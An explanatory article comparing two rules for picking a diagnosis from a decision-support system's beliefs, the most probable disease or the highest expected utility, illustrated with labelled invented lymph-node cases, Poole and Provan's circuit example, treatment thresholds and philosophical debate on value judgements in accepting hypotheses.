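# Choosing a recommended diagnosis from a system's degrees of belief: the most believed disease or the highest expected utility

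## The two rules and a case in which they disagree

A diagnostic decision-support system is a computer program that takes a patient's findings, such as symptoms, laboratory results or the look of a tissue sample under the microscope, and lists diseases that could explain them. It usually gives each disease a number for how strongly the findings point to it. Researchers have built such systems since the 1960s, and they now include specialist programs for a single organ, symptom checkers for the public and large language models.

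Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, revises the probability of each disease as a pathologist reports observations. A team at Stanford University and the University of Southern California began work on it in 1983. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes a session with it. The screen first shows the probability of each disease given only that a surgeon has removed a lymph node for examination. The pathologist then reports that follicles, which are round clusters of cells, fill more than 90% of the tissue section, and the probabilities change. After three more observations, the early phase of AIDS is the only disease left on the list.

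*A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Cahan and Cimino, 2017) cites an evaluation of 23 symptom checkers in which the checkers ranked the correct disease first in 34% of test cases and in the top 20 in 58%. Language models can also produce ranked lists of diagnoses. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) scores each candidate diagnosis using the probability that the model assigns to the words of its name, and takes the highest-scoring candidate as the model's prediction.

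A surgeon waiting for a pathologist's report needs one diagnosis, because treatment depends on it, so a system that assigns a degree of belief to each disease needs a rule for choosing one. The obvious candidate is the maximum-belief rule, under which the system chooses the disease with the highest degree of belief. Under the expected-utility rule, the system compares what would happen to the patient under each diagnosis it could give, allowing for the chance that the diagnosis is wrong, and chooses the one with the best expected outcome. The two rules can lead to the same diagnosis. When they differ, the disease recommended under the expected-utility rule is not the most likely one, and the patient may well not have it.

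### Beliefs, utilities and expected values

Each disease on the list is a hypothesis. Unless stated otherwise, the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases, so exactly one hypothesis is true.

A degree of belief is any number that represents how strongly a system holds a hypothesis. It may be just a score, where higher means stronger and only the order of the scores is meaningful. A probability must also lie between 0 and 1, and if exactly one hypothesis is true, the probabilities of all the hypotheses must add up to 1. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, explain that a subjective probability expresses what a person believes given their current information, so it changes as new information comes in. The prior probability of a disease is its probability before the findings are known. Its posterior probability, written p(i) for disease i, is its probability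 given all the findings in the case.

Treating probabilities as beliefs lets a system use an expert's judgement where measurement is impractical. Pathfinder contained more than 14,000 probabilities, some around one in a million, and measuring each by experiment would have taken far too much time and money, so most had to come from an expert.

Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the person concerned. It differs from money. *Decision Theory in Medicine* gives the example of $100, which has a different value for a rich man than for a poor one. In diagnosis, an outcome has two parts: the disease the patient has and the disease the doctors name. The diagnostic utility U(i,j) measures how good or bad it is for the patient to have disease i and get diagnosis j. According to Heckerman and colleagues, it depends on factors such as the length of the patient's life, the pain of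 the disease and its treatment, the distress to patient and family, and the expense. The diagnosis j therefore stands for everything that follows from it, and U(i,j) would measure little if people acted the same way on hearing "Hodgkin's disease" as on hearing "viral infection".

It is often easier to think about what a mistake costs. The loss from diagnosis j is the utility the patient gives up compared with a correct diagnosis:

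L(i,j) = U(i,i) − U(i,j)

A correct diagnosis has a loss of zero, however bad the disease.

Expected value is an average that weights each possible outcome by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry without the umbrella has 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

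If the chance of rain stays at 0.6 but the utilities change to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking free, the order of the three outcomes is the same as before. But leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home even though rain is more likely than not. In medicine too, the best act can be one that suits the less probable state of the world, and finding it requires knowing how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as their order.

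The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two families of argument for maximising expected utility. One is that doing so gives good results over a long run of choices. The other rests on representation theorems, which prove that a person whose preferences meet certain rational constraints maximises expected utility.

### The formulas

With these terms, each rule fits on a line.

**Maximum-belief rule:** recommend the i with the highest p(i).

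**Expected-utility rule:** recommend the j with the highest Σᵢ p(i) U(i,j).

The sign Σᵢ means "add up over every disease i". Under the expected-utility rule, the system calculates a total for each diagnosis j it could give. It multiplies the probability of each disease i the patient might have by the utility of having that disease and getting diagnosis j, then adds the products. It recommends the diagnosis with the largest total.

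The system can also choose the diagnosis j with the lowest expected loss, Σᵢ p(i) L(i,j). This always agrees with choosing the highest expected utility because, by the definition of loss, the expected loss of j equals Σᵢ p(i) U(i,i) minus the expected utility of j, and the sum Σᵢ p(i) U(i,i) is the same for every j.

For three diseases, the maximum-belief rule requires a builder to supply three numbers, and only their order matters. The expected-utility rule requires three probabilities and a three-by-three table of utilities.

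*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013), a 1988 paper cited here by the year of its online reissue, compares the two rules in an evaluation of Pathfinder. It describes choosing the hypothesis with the highest degree of belief as a common practice among systems that reason under uncertainty.

The idea of weighing values in diagnosis is older than most of those systems and goes back to *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, an article in *Science* by Ledley and Lusted (1959). Its subtitle lists symbolic logic, probability and value theory as aids to understanding how physicians reason. *Decision Theory in Medicine* treats their work as the first application of decision theory to clinical problems.

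Later work on diagnosis often dropped the values and kept the probabilities. Poole and Provan (2013), in *What Is an Optimal Diagnosis?*, a reissue of a 1990 paper, contrast Ledley and Lusted's "classic utility-based approach" with the formal theories of their own day, most of which produced a hypothesis but did not cover treatment. They name INTERNIST, a program for internal medicine, and MEDAS among the systems that took the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability as the diagnosis. Henrion and colleagues offer a partial explanation: many researchers in artificial intelligence had lost interest in decision theory because they thought it was computationally intractable and too limited to express what experts know.

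### Viral infection, cat-scratch disease or Hodgkin's disease

Suppose a patient has a swollen lymph node and a system has narrowed the diagnosis to three hypotheses. A viral infection has probability 0.80 and will clear up without treatment. Cat-scratch disease, an infection that antibiotics can treat, has probability 0.10. Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, also has probability 0.10.

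The probabilities and losses in this example are invented, though the largest loss is based on real figures. Losses are measured in points, with death at 100. Heckerman put the chance of curing Hodgkin's disease at 90% if treatment starts at once. If the doctors mistake it for something harmless, the disease progresses, and by the time the patient returns with major symptoms, the chance of a cure is under 20%. The mistake lowers the chance of a cure by about 70 percentage points, which is a loss of 70 points if failure to cure is counted as death.

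The other mistakes carry smaller losses. A patient wrongly diagnosed with Hodgkin's disease goes through unnecessary radiotherapy and chemotherapy, with an assumed loss of 5. Diagnosing cat-scratch disease as a viral infection leaves a treatable infection untreated, with a loss of 0.5. Diagnosing a viral infection as cat-scratch disease leads to several weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, with a loss of 0.01.

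| The patient has | Probability | Loss if the diagnosis is "viral" | Loss if it is "cat-scratch" | Loss if it is "Hodgkin's" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 0.80 | 0 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Cat-scratch disease | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Hodgkin's disease | 0.10 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| **Expected loss** | | **7.05** | **7.008** | **4.5** |

The bottom row comes from multiplying each loss by the probability in its row and adding down the column:

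- "Viral": 0.80 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 70 = 7.05
- "Cat-scratch": 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.10 × 70 = 7.008
- "Hodgkin's": 0.80 × 5 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.10 × 0 = 4.5

The maximum-belief rule recommends "viral", while the expected-utility rule recommends "Hodgkin's". Although "viral" is the most probable diagnosis, it is the worst of the three recommendations by the losses in the table.

If the system labels 100 patients with exactly these findings "viral", it is right for 80 of them but misses ten cases of Hodgkin's disease, which account for 700 of the 705 points lost. If it labels them all "Hodgkin's", it is wrong for 90, but each error loses only 5 points, for a total of 450. "Cat-scratch" does slightly better than "viral", although a viral infection is eight times as probable, because giving antibiotics to the 80 patients with a virus loses 0.8 points altogether, while treating the ten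 with cat-scratch disease saves 5.

Many readers will reasonably object to sending 90 healthy or mildly ill people for chemotherapy, since in practice a doctor would order another test first, an option that this three-way choice leaves out. They may also think that a loss of 5 is too low for needless cancer treatment. If that loss is raised to 10, "Hodgkin's" has an expected loss of 9, and the best recommendation becomes "cat-scratch", which is still a disease with only a 10% chance of being present. The recommendation changes at a loss of about 7.8. Heckerman and colleagues deliberately leave a very similar case open. With mononucleosis, a harmless infection, at 0.9 and Hodgkin's disease at 0.1, they write that whether to treat now or wait depends on how the patient feels about the possible outcomes, and that patients may differ dramatically.

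### "You probably have X" and "we should proceed as if you had X"

A system that follows the expected-utility rule would print "Hodgkin's disease" for this patient. Given the table and only three choices, that is the best available advice about what to do, although it would be false nine times in ten as a statement about what is wrong. The advice doesn't contradict the statement "You probably have a viral infection", which is also true of this patient. The word "diagnosis" covers both advice about what to do and statements about what is wrong, so a patient or clinician can mistake one for the other.

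Doctors often treat improbable or unconfirmed diseases, and doing so does not amount to telling the patient that they have the disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a patient with a sore throat. A physician who thinks a streptococcal infection is probable enough may prescribe an antibiotic without knowing that the patient has the infection, if the likely benefit outweighs the harm. Heckerman and colleagues suggest that antibiotics may be appropriate for syphilis even at a probability of 0.001, because the patient may prefer the drug's side effects to a small chance of leaving the disease untreated.

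In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in emergency triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. They separate what is likely to be true from how much each kind of error matters, and note that two clinicians can agree on the probability of an emergency and still recommend different things. Hospitals have long written such judgements into their protocols for stroke and sepsis, under which staff accept false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. When Yamin and colleagues told capable language models how to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral, the models changed their recommendations accordingly.

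Mistaking either statement for the other does harm. A patient who takes "Hodgkin's disease" as a finding will believe that cancer is likely when the chance is one in ten. A clinician who takes "viral infection, 80%" as advice may send the patient home. Cahan and Cimino warn about the second mistake, observing that the most probable disease may have little effect on the patient's outcome, while missing a less likely but severe one can have grave consequences.

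The confusion can also lead people to misjudge a system. Someone who checks only how often the named disease is present would count "Hodgkin's" as a failure in 90 of the 100 cases above. Heckerman's distinction between a good decision and a good outcome applies here, because a decision can fit what the decision-maker knows and prefers and still turn out badly through bad luck. The simplest protection is for the system to show the probabilities and the recommendation separately, with a label for each. For this patient, it would show viral infection as the most probable disease, at 80%, and Hodgkin's disease as the one to act on, at 10%, along with the losses that led to the advice.

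## First step: settle what the diagnosis is for and which hypotheses are on the list

Before choosing between the two rules, a builder needs to know what people will do with the system's answer. Poole and Provan argue that which diagnosis is best depends on how it will be used. Probability theory alone doesn't settle the choice, because it requires a system to use all the available evidence but leaves open which hypotheses, or combinations of hypotheses, the system should calculate probabilities for.

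Poole and Provan list four things a diagnosis can be for:

- finding out exactly what is wrong, as an engineer must do before redesigning a part that keeps failing
- explaining the symptoms in terms that people can understand
- deciding what to fix or treat
- relieving the symptoms whatever their cause, as when a doctor brings down a fever or an engineer restores power in an emergency

A doctor usually has to treat the patient and explain the treatment, and one diagnosis may not serve both purposes. The best treatment may be a compromise between several possible diseases, and a compromise explains poorly. Finding an exact explanation may take effort that doesn't help the patient.

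### A circuit with several "best" diagnoses

Poole and Provan illustrate the point with an electrical circuit that has four gates, a, b, c and d. Each gate should be open, so that no current passes, and is faulty if it has shorted. Current flows through the circuit if a has shorted, or if b has shorted along with at least one of c and d. The gates fail independently, with prior probabilities of 0.016 for a, 0.1 for b, 0.15 for c and 0.1 for d. Someone then observes a current.

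The probability of a current is 0.016 + 0.984 × 0.1 × 0.235, or about 0.0391, where 0.235 is the chance that at least one of c and d has shorted. A short in a always produces a current, so the posterior probability of a fault in a is 0.016 ÷ 0.0391 = 0.409. Similar calculations give 0.632 for b, 0.439 for c and 0.292 for d. The four probabilities add up to more than 1 because several gates can be faulty at once.

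The best diagnosis now depends on what the system treats as a hypothesis.

| The system looks for | Best diagnosis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The gate most likely to be faulty, whatever the state of the others | b | 0.632 |
| The most probable state of all four gates | b and c faulty, a and d sound | 0.340 |
| The most probable minimal set of faults that would explain the current | a | 0.409 |
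| The only faulty gate, assuming that there is just one | a | 1 |

The rows disagree even though they all apply the maximum-belief rule. Gate b is the most likely to be faulty, yet a fault in b alone could not have produced the current. Assuming a single fault raises the probability that a is faulty from 41% to 100%, and a medical system that assumes each patient has one disease could become overconfident in the same way. The second row's answer is also fragile, because lowering the prior probability for c from 0.15 to 0.12 makes a fault in a alone the most probable state of the circuit, while b remains the gate most likely to be faulty.

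Poole and Provan then suppose that repairing a faulty gate gains $1, repairing a sound one loses $1, and leaving a gate alone costs nothing. Repairing a gate that is faulty with probability p has an expected value of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars, which is positive only if p is above 0.5. The mechanic should therefore repair only b. Poole and Provan call this peculiar for anyone who wants to fix everything that is wrong, and it leaves a 41% chance that current still flows through a.

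If there is also a $10 penalty for every faulty gate left in place, repairing a gate is still worth 2p − 1, but leaving it is worth −10p, so repair is better whenever p is above 1/12, or about 0.083. Even d, the gate least likely to be faulty, is far above that threshold. Repairing it has an expected loss of $0.42, against $2.92 for leaving it. The best plan is to replace all four gates, at a total expected loss of about $0.46, whereas replacing only b would lose about $11.14. The probability that all four gates are faulty is only 0.0006, so the best repair order, "a, b, c and d", is almost certainly wrong as a diagnosis of which gates are faulty.

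In another version, the repairs for a and d interact. The mechanic then needs the probabilities that both are faulty (0.041), that only a is (0.368), that only d is (0.251) and that neither is (0.340). No row of the table gives these probabilities. The builder therefore has to look at the available repairs first and then decide which hypotheses to list.

### How finely to divide the diseases

Choosing the hypotheses includes choosing how detailed they are. Poole and Provan give the example of a broken computer with four circuit boards. If the owner needs it running as soon as possible, the useful diagnosis is which board to replace. If there is time and boards are expensive, it may be better to find the faulty component on the board.

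Under the maximum-belief rule, dividing a disease into types can change the diagnosis even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose a patient has a viral infection with probability 0.30, cat-scratch disease with probability 0.25 and Hodgkin's disease with probability 0.45. A system with these three diseases on its list will name Hodgkin's disease. If the builder divides Hodgkin's disease into nine types, each with probability 0.05, the system will name the viral infection instead. The rule therefore disfavors the diseases that the list divides most finely, which may well be the serious ones if specialists have studied them most closely.

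The expected-utility rule leads to the same treatment on both lists if the nine types share a treatment and a prognosis. The results below use the losses from the earlier example (70 points for missing Hodgkin's disease, 5 for treating it needlessly, and small losses for confusing the two infections).

| Recommendation | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 0.30 | 31.6 |
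| Cat-scratch disease | 0.25 | 31.5 |
| Hodgkin's disease, as one entry | 0.45 | 2.75 |
| Any one of the nine types | 0.05 | 2.75 |

Naming the wrong type does no harm if the patient gets the right treatment anyway. Each type therefore has the same expected loss as the whole group, 0.55 × 5 = 2.75, so a system can choose among the nine types at random.

If the types need different treatments, the division rightly matters. If confusing one type with another carries a loss of 10 points, naming any single type has an expected loss of 2.75 + 0.40 × 10 = 6.75. That is still far better than "viral", but a test that distinguishes the types could now benefit the patient, and a system with a single entry for Hodgkin's disease would not show this.

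A builder who wants a system to guide treatment can group diseases when confusing them would not make the patient worse off, and should otherwise list them separately. Poole and Provan suggest grouping liver diseases whose differences don't affect the utilities, and Pathfinder's builders grouped diseases to save work. A finer list may still be useful for a system meant to explain the symptoms.

Irrelevant details can distort the answer too. Poole and Provan imagine a patient whose symptoms suggest either flu or yellow fever, with flu more probable. Someone adds a variable for where the patient was two weeks earlier, and the system then looks for the most probable combination of disease and place.

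Suppose flu has probability 0.9 and yellow fever 0.1, and the world is divided into 100 places, one of which is Africa. If the patient has flu, all the places are equally likely, so each combination of flu and a place has probability 0.009. If the patient has yellow fever, the chance that they were in Africa is 0.8, so "yellow fever and Africa" has probability 0.08. That makes it the most probable combination, although flu is still nine times as probable as yellow fever and nobody has asked the patient where they were. The expected-utility rule avoids this distortion. If the place makes no difference to the treatment, the calculation adds up the probabilities over all the places, which again gives 0.9 for flu and 0.1 for yellow fever.

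### Patients with several diseases

Many patients have more than one disease. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1990, reissued 2013) describes a model of internal medicine with 534 diseases and 4,040 possible findings. Each disease may be present or absent regardless of the others, so the model allows 2⁵³⁴ combinations, a number with 161 digits.

The maximum-belief rule is hard to define for such a model. A system that names the most probable single disease ignores the others the patient may have. It can't solve this by adding pairs of diseases to the list, because a pair is never more probable than either of its members. It could instead name the most probable combination, as in the second row of the circuit table, but with hundreds of diseases even that combination may have a tiny probability. Peng and Reggia, whom Poole and Provan credit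 with noticing this problem, proposed reporting a set of combinations that together cover a chosen share of cases.

Heckerman and Horvitz start from the treatments. For each treatment and disease, they calculate the lowest probability at which the treatment would be worthwhile if the patient had no other disease. This threshold brings up improbable but treatable diseases such as syphilis, which a program that used only probabilities would probably leave out.

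A treatment for one disease can also affect another. Prednisone treats herpes zoster of the cornea, but it can do great harm if the patient has herpes simplex there, and both infections cause a red eye. The physician therefore has to consider them together, just as the mechanic had to consider a and d together.

Judging each disease separately can also rule out a treatment that the patient needs, as Heckerman and Horvitz acknowledge about their own shortcut. Suppose that a drug's side effects lower utility by 1 point and that treating each of two diseases with it raises utility by 10 points. Either disease alone would justify the drug at a probability above 0.10. If a patient has a 0.09 chance of each, neither disease justifies the drug alone, but the expected benefit from the two together is 1.8 points. This exceeds the 1 point lost to side effects, so the patient should have the drug. Heckerman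 and Horvitz conjectured that such cases would be rare but had not yet tested this.

Assuming that exactly one disease is present avoids these complications. The assumption is safest when each case has one main explanation, as may be true of a single tissue sample. Otherwise, the i in U(i,j) has to stand for a combination of diseases and the j for a combination of treatments.

### Who should apply the values

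If the best diagnosis depends on its use, someone has to judge how bad each error would be. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the person who assesses the evidence should make this judgment. A system that must display a single diagnosis is a good test of their positions because it cannot show probabilities or reservations.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when its probability is high enough. That threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient requires stronger evidence than the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

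This argument also applies to the maximum-belief rule, even though the rule has no threshold. The rule selects the top disease whether its probability is 0.80 or 0.30, and a surgeon who sees one name on the screen will take it as the accepted diagnosis. By choosing the rule, the builder has decided that any probability is high enough as long as no other disease has a higher one, whether the disease is a cold or a cancer. That is a judgement about how serious different errors are, even if the builder never thought of it as one. Rudner worried that scientists would make such judgements unconsciously, and he wanted them to state their values precisely. He doesn't settle whose values a medical system should use.

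Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, and let others decide. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The probability may be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a physician to inoculate a child. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch will give one of them the wrong answer. Always using the strictest standard would deprive the vet of a vaccine that is good enough for monkeys.

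Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that anyone who reports that a hypothesis has probability p accepts another hypothesis, that its probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. Critics have objected that this leads to an endless series of probabilities about probabilities, but *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* answers that in practice the series soon ends. For example, in an experiment on whether a chemical causes cancer in rats, researchers can estimate how likely pathologists are to have misjudged the tissue samples, and stop there.

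The tissue samples raise a harder problem for Jeffrey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes Heather Douglas's study of such experiments with dioxin, in which experts often disagreed about whether a sample was cancerous, and the consequences of underestimating the danger affected how they classified it. Similarly, if pathologists label doubtful samples as cancer as a precaution, a diagnostic system that learns from their labels will give cancer too high a probability. The expected-utility rule would then count the harm of a missed cancer twice, in the probabilities and again in the utilities.

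A system that can show only one name can't follow Jeffrey's main proposal, but he also allows making a separate decision for each use. In diagnosis, that means applying the expected-utility rule with the utilities of the patient concerned. Using one fixed table of utilities for all patients would repeat the mistake with the vaccine, since patients' preferences differ. *Transforming clinical reasoning* similarly warns that decisions optimised for a population should not override an individual's values.

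Whoever specifies the display therefore strongly influences whether the system must contain value judgements. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion partly by considering how scientists have to communicate their results. Gregor Betz argues instead that scientists can largely avoid value judgements if they express their uncertainty carefully, but a display that shows only the name of one disease cannot express uncertainty.

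The system could show one extra sentence that makes its advice conditional on how bad each error would be. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* discusses the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's proposal that scientists accept hypotheses only conditionally. Seismologists who see a 5% chance of a major earthquake could advise people to leave home if being caught there would be at least 20 times as bad as leaving needlessly. For the patient with a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, the system could advise treatment if missing the disease would be more than about nine times as bad as treating the patient needlessly, since 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9. The patient and doctor could then make that comparison themselves.

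Isaac Levi defended acceptance against both Rudner and Jeffrey. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), he argued that accepting a hypothesis need not mean acting on it, and that a scientist can accept one simply because they want true and informative beliefs. The values involved are then cognitive and don't include the harm an error might do to a patient.

Levi later turned this into a rule, which Seidenfeld describes in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*. The investigator lists k possible answers and chooses a boldness b between 0 and 1. They then reject every answer with a probability below b/k and accept that the truth lies among the rest. Greater boldness leads to a more informative belief but also a greater risk of error.

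Levi's rule also depends on how the list divides the diseases. When b is 1, the cut-off on the list of three is 1/3, so for the patient with a 0.45 chance of Hodgkin's disease, the investigator rejects both infections and accepts Hodgkin's disease. On the list of eleven, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 0.091. The probability of each of the nine types of Hodgkin's disease is below that, so the investigator rejects them all and accepts "viral infection or cat-scratch disease".

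Levi would not have seen this as a flaw, because in his theory the list expresses what the investigator wants to know, and "Which disease is it?" is a different question from "Which disease, and which type?" A more general version of the rule, in *Giving up Certainties*, also lets the investigator give the answers different weights, though the builder still has to choose them. If the two infections each get a weight of 1/3 and the nine types share the remaining third equally, the cut-off for each type drops to 1/27, or about 0.037. The rule then rejects both infections and none of the nine types, so the investigator accepts Hodgkin's disease on the long list as well.

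Levi's theory suits a system whose purpose is to find out what is wrong, but it offers little support for the maximum-belief rule. An investigator who follows Levi often leaves several diseases open or suspends judgement altogether, and a display with room for one name can't show either result. Basing treatment on an accepted diagnosis is also risky. As Seidenfeld explains, Levi's investigator treats an accepted belief as certain when making practical decisions, though they may revise it later. For the patient with an 80% chance of a viral infection, a boldness above 0.3 is enough to accept "viral" and reject the rest. Hodgkin's disease is then left out of the calculation, and the expected loss of sending the patient home falls from 7.05 points to zero, although the chance of cancer is still one in ten. A system that passes its diagnosis to a clinician or another program to plan treatment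 should therefore also pass on the probabilities of the other diseases.

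## When the two rules agree and when they part

Once a builder has fixed the list of hypotheses, whether the choice of rule matters depends on the losses. Under some tables of losses, the two rules recommend the same disease for every patient, while under others they are sure to agree only when one disease is probable enough.

### Equal losses for every error

Under zero-one loss, every wrong diagnosis loses 1 and every right one loses 0. Naming disease j is wrong whenever the patient has any other disease on the list, so its expected loss is the total probability of the others. Because all the probabilities add up to 1, that total is

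Σᵢ p(i) L(i,j) = 1 − p(j)

When every wrong diagnosis loses the same number of points and a correct one loses none, the disease with the highest probability has the lowest expected loss, so both rules recommend it. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) gives this as a textbook result. For example, if each error loses 1 point, diseases with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have expected losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. If each error loses 40 points, the expected losses are 20, 28 and 32, and the ranking is the same.

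Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, rests on the same assumption that all errors are equally bad, because the error rate is the average zero-one loss. A team that buys the most accurate of three systems has therefore made this assumption, even if nobody on the team wrote down a loss.

Equal losses for errors don't require equally serious diseases. Suppose that having disease i with a wrong diagnosis has utility a(i), and that a right diagnosis adds a fixed bonus b, which is positive and the same for every disease. The expected utility of naming j is then

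Σᵢ p(i) a(i) + b p(j)

The sum at the front is the same whichever disease the system names, so only p(j) matters and the rules agree again. Even if the list included a cold and a fatal cancer, with very different values of a(i), the most probable disease would still be the best recommendation as long as a correct diagnosis helped the patient equally in both cases.

One drawback of working with losses instead of utilities is that a table's entries may be measured from different baselines, which Elkan (2001) warns against in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In a well-known dataset on German loan applicants, the table puts the cost of refusing a good customer at 1, the cost of lending to a bad one at 5, and the cost of either correct decision at 0. Elkan argues that refusing a good customer and refusing a bad one should have the same cost, because the bank is left with the same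 money either way. Suppose the bank lends to one good customer and one bad one, and refuses one of each. It loses 4, whereas it would gain 4 by lending to four good customers. These results differ by 8, but the total costs calculated from the table differ by only 6.

The losses L(i,j) also have a separate zero for each disease. This doesn't affect the choice of a diagnosis for one patient, because losses and utilities lead to the same choice. The bank's lending decisions are unaffected for the same reason. But a table of losses can't show whether one group of patients ended up better off than another group with different diseases.

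### A bonus that differs by disease

A correct diagnosis usually helps more with some diseases than with others. If naming disease i correctly adds b(i) to the utility, the expected utility of naming j is Σᵢ p(i) a(i) + p(j) b(j), so the expected-utility rule recommends the disease with the highest p(i)b(i).

In an invented example, a system gives a patient with memory loss a 0.95 probability of Alzheimer's disease and a 0.05 probability of vitamin B12 deficiency. Recognising Alzheimer's disease has a bonus of 1 point because it lets the family plan, and recognising the deficiency has a bonus of 30 because a doctor can treat it. Multiplying each bonus by its probability gives expected utilities of 0.95 and 1.5, so the system should recommend the deficiency, although Alzheimer's disease is more probable. At these probabilities, it should do so whenever the bonus for the deficiency is more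 than 19 times the bonus for Alzheimer's disease.

If b(i) is zero, the system will never recommend disease i while any other disease offers a gain, even if i has a probability of 0.99. Builders who count only the benefits of treatment will get this result for every untreatable disease, and many patients would object to it. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* includes telling a patient about an untreatable disease among the medical decisions that need their own threshold. A builder who agrees has to include some value for knowing the diagnosis in b(i).

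Systems often include, without anyone noticing, a bonus b(i) equal to 1 divided by the prior probability of disease i. This bonus removes the advantage of common diseases, so the rule selects the disease that makes the findings most likely. Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood rule. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) discusses it for neural networks that label street scenes for self-driving cars. With this rule, a network overlooks far fewer rare objects but also marks many more that aren't there.

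Ferrer shows that balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers over the diseases, implies the same bonus. If 1% of patients have a disease, an error on one of them weighs 99 times as much as an error on a patient without it. But rarity is a poor guide to severity. An error on a rare, harmless rash would weigh far more than an error on a heart attack, which is common.

The formula p(i)b(i) works only if the loss depends on the disease the patient has and not on which wrong diagnosis the system gives. A false diagnosis of cancer can lead to chemotherapy, while a false diagnosis of a cold leads to very little, so a system that considers both needs the full table of losses. Such a table can also rule out a diagnosis altogether. Elkan notes that if one answer never leads to a greater loss than another, whatever the truth, a system need never give the other. Chan and colleagues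 deliberately set the loss for naming "sky" at 1,000, so their network never named it. They reasoned that overlooking the sky endangers nobody.

### The decision threshold for a single disease

Often the only question is whether to act as if one particular disease were present. A false positive, which means acting when the disease is absent, loses C_FP. A false negative, which means failing to act when it is present, loses C_FN. If the disease has probability p, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)C_FP and not acting has an expected loss of pC_FN. Acting is better when

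(1 − p)C_FP < pC_FN

and rearranging gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. With a loss of 5 for treating Hodgkin's disease needlessly and 70 for missing it, the threshold is 5/75, or about 6.7%. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) gives the same short proof and describes the result as standard. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so 1 and 14 would give the same threshold as 5 and 70.

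With two hypotheses, "present" and "absent", the maximum-belief rule always puts the threshold at 50%, which is right only if both errors are equally bad. For Hodgkin's disease, the two rules disagree about every patient whose probability of having the disease is between 6.7% and 50%. If the losses were reversed, with 70 for needless treatment and 5 for a missed case, the expected-utility threshold would be 93.3%, and the maximum-belief rule would lead doctors to treat too many patients instead of too few.

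If a patient's probability of disease, p, lies between the correct threshold and 50%, the harm from using 50% as the threshold is (C_FP + C_FN) times the gap between p and the correct threshold. For Hodgkin's disease, the harm is 2.5 points at a 10% chance and 25 points at 40%, and it is greatest for patients just below 50%.

The two rules differ only for patients whose probabilities fall between the two thresholds, so the practical effect depends on how many such patients there are. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (Jakaite and Schetinin, 2026) gives an example with knee osteoarthritis. Patients fall into three groups of equal size, with probabilities of 0.15, 0.40 and 0.75. A missed case has a loss of 2 and a false alarm a loss of 1, so the correct threshold is one third. Using this threshold instead of 50% changes the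 decision only for the middle group, and the average loss per patient falls from 0.450 to 0.383, a reduction of about 15%.

A builder can also move the threshold without changing the rule. Elkan proves a formula for changing the mix of training cases so that a program with a 50% threshold behaves as if it had a different one. To get a threshold of 6.7%, the builder would keep only one in 14 of the cases without the disease. Elkan advises against this because it has little effect on some common learning methods, and recommends training on the data as they are and applying the losses afterwards. Separating the two steps also lets a clinician see and question the losses.

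### Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold

Physicians know this formula from the work of Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it with their definitions. The benefit of treatment is the difference in utility between treating and not treating a patient who has the disease. The harm is the utility that a patient without the disease loses by having the treatment. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

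harm / (harm + benefit)

This is the same threshold, because missing a case loses the benefit of treatment and treating a healthy patient causes the harm. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi explain in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* that the model assumes one possible illness and one effective treatment, and that patients who have the illness also suffer the side effects. The benefit in the formula is therefore what remains after subtracting those side effects.

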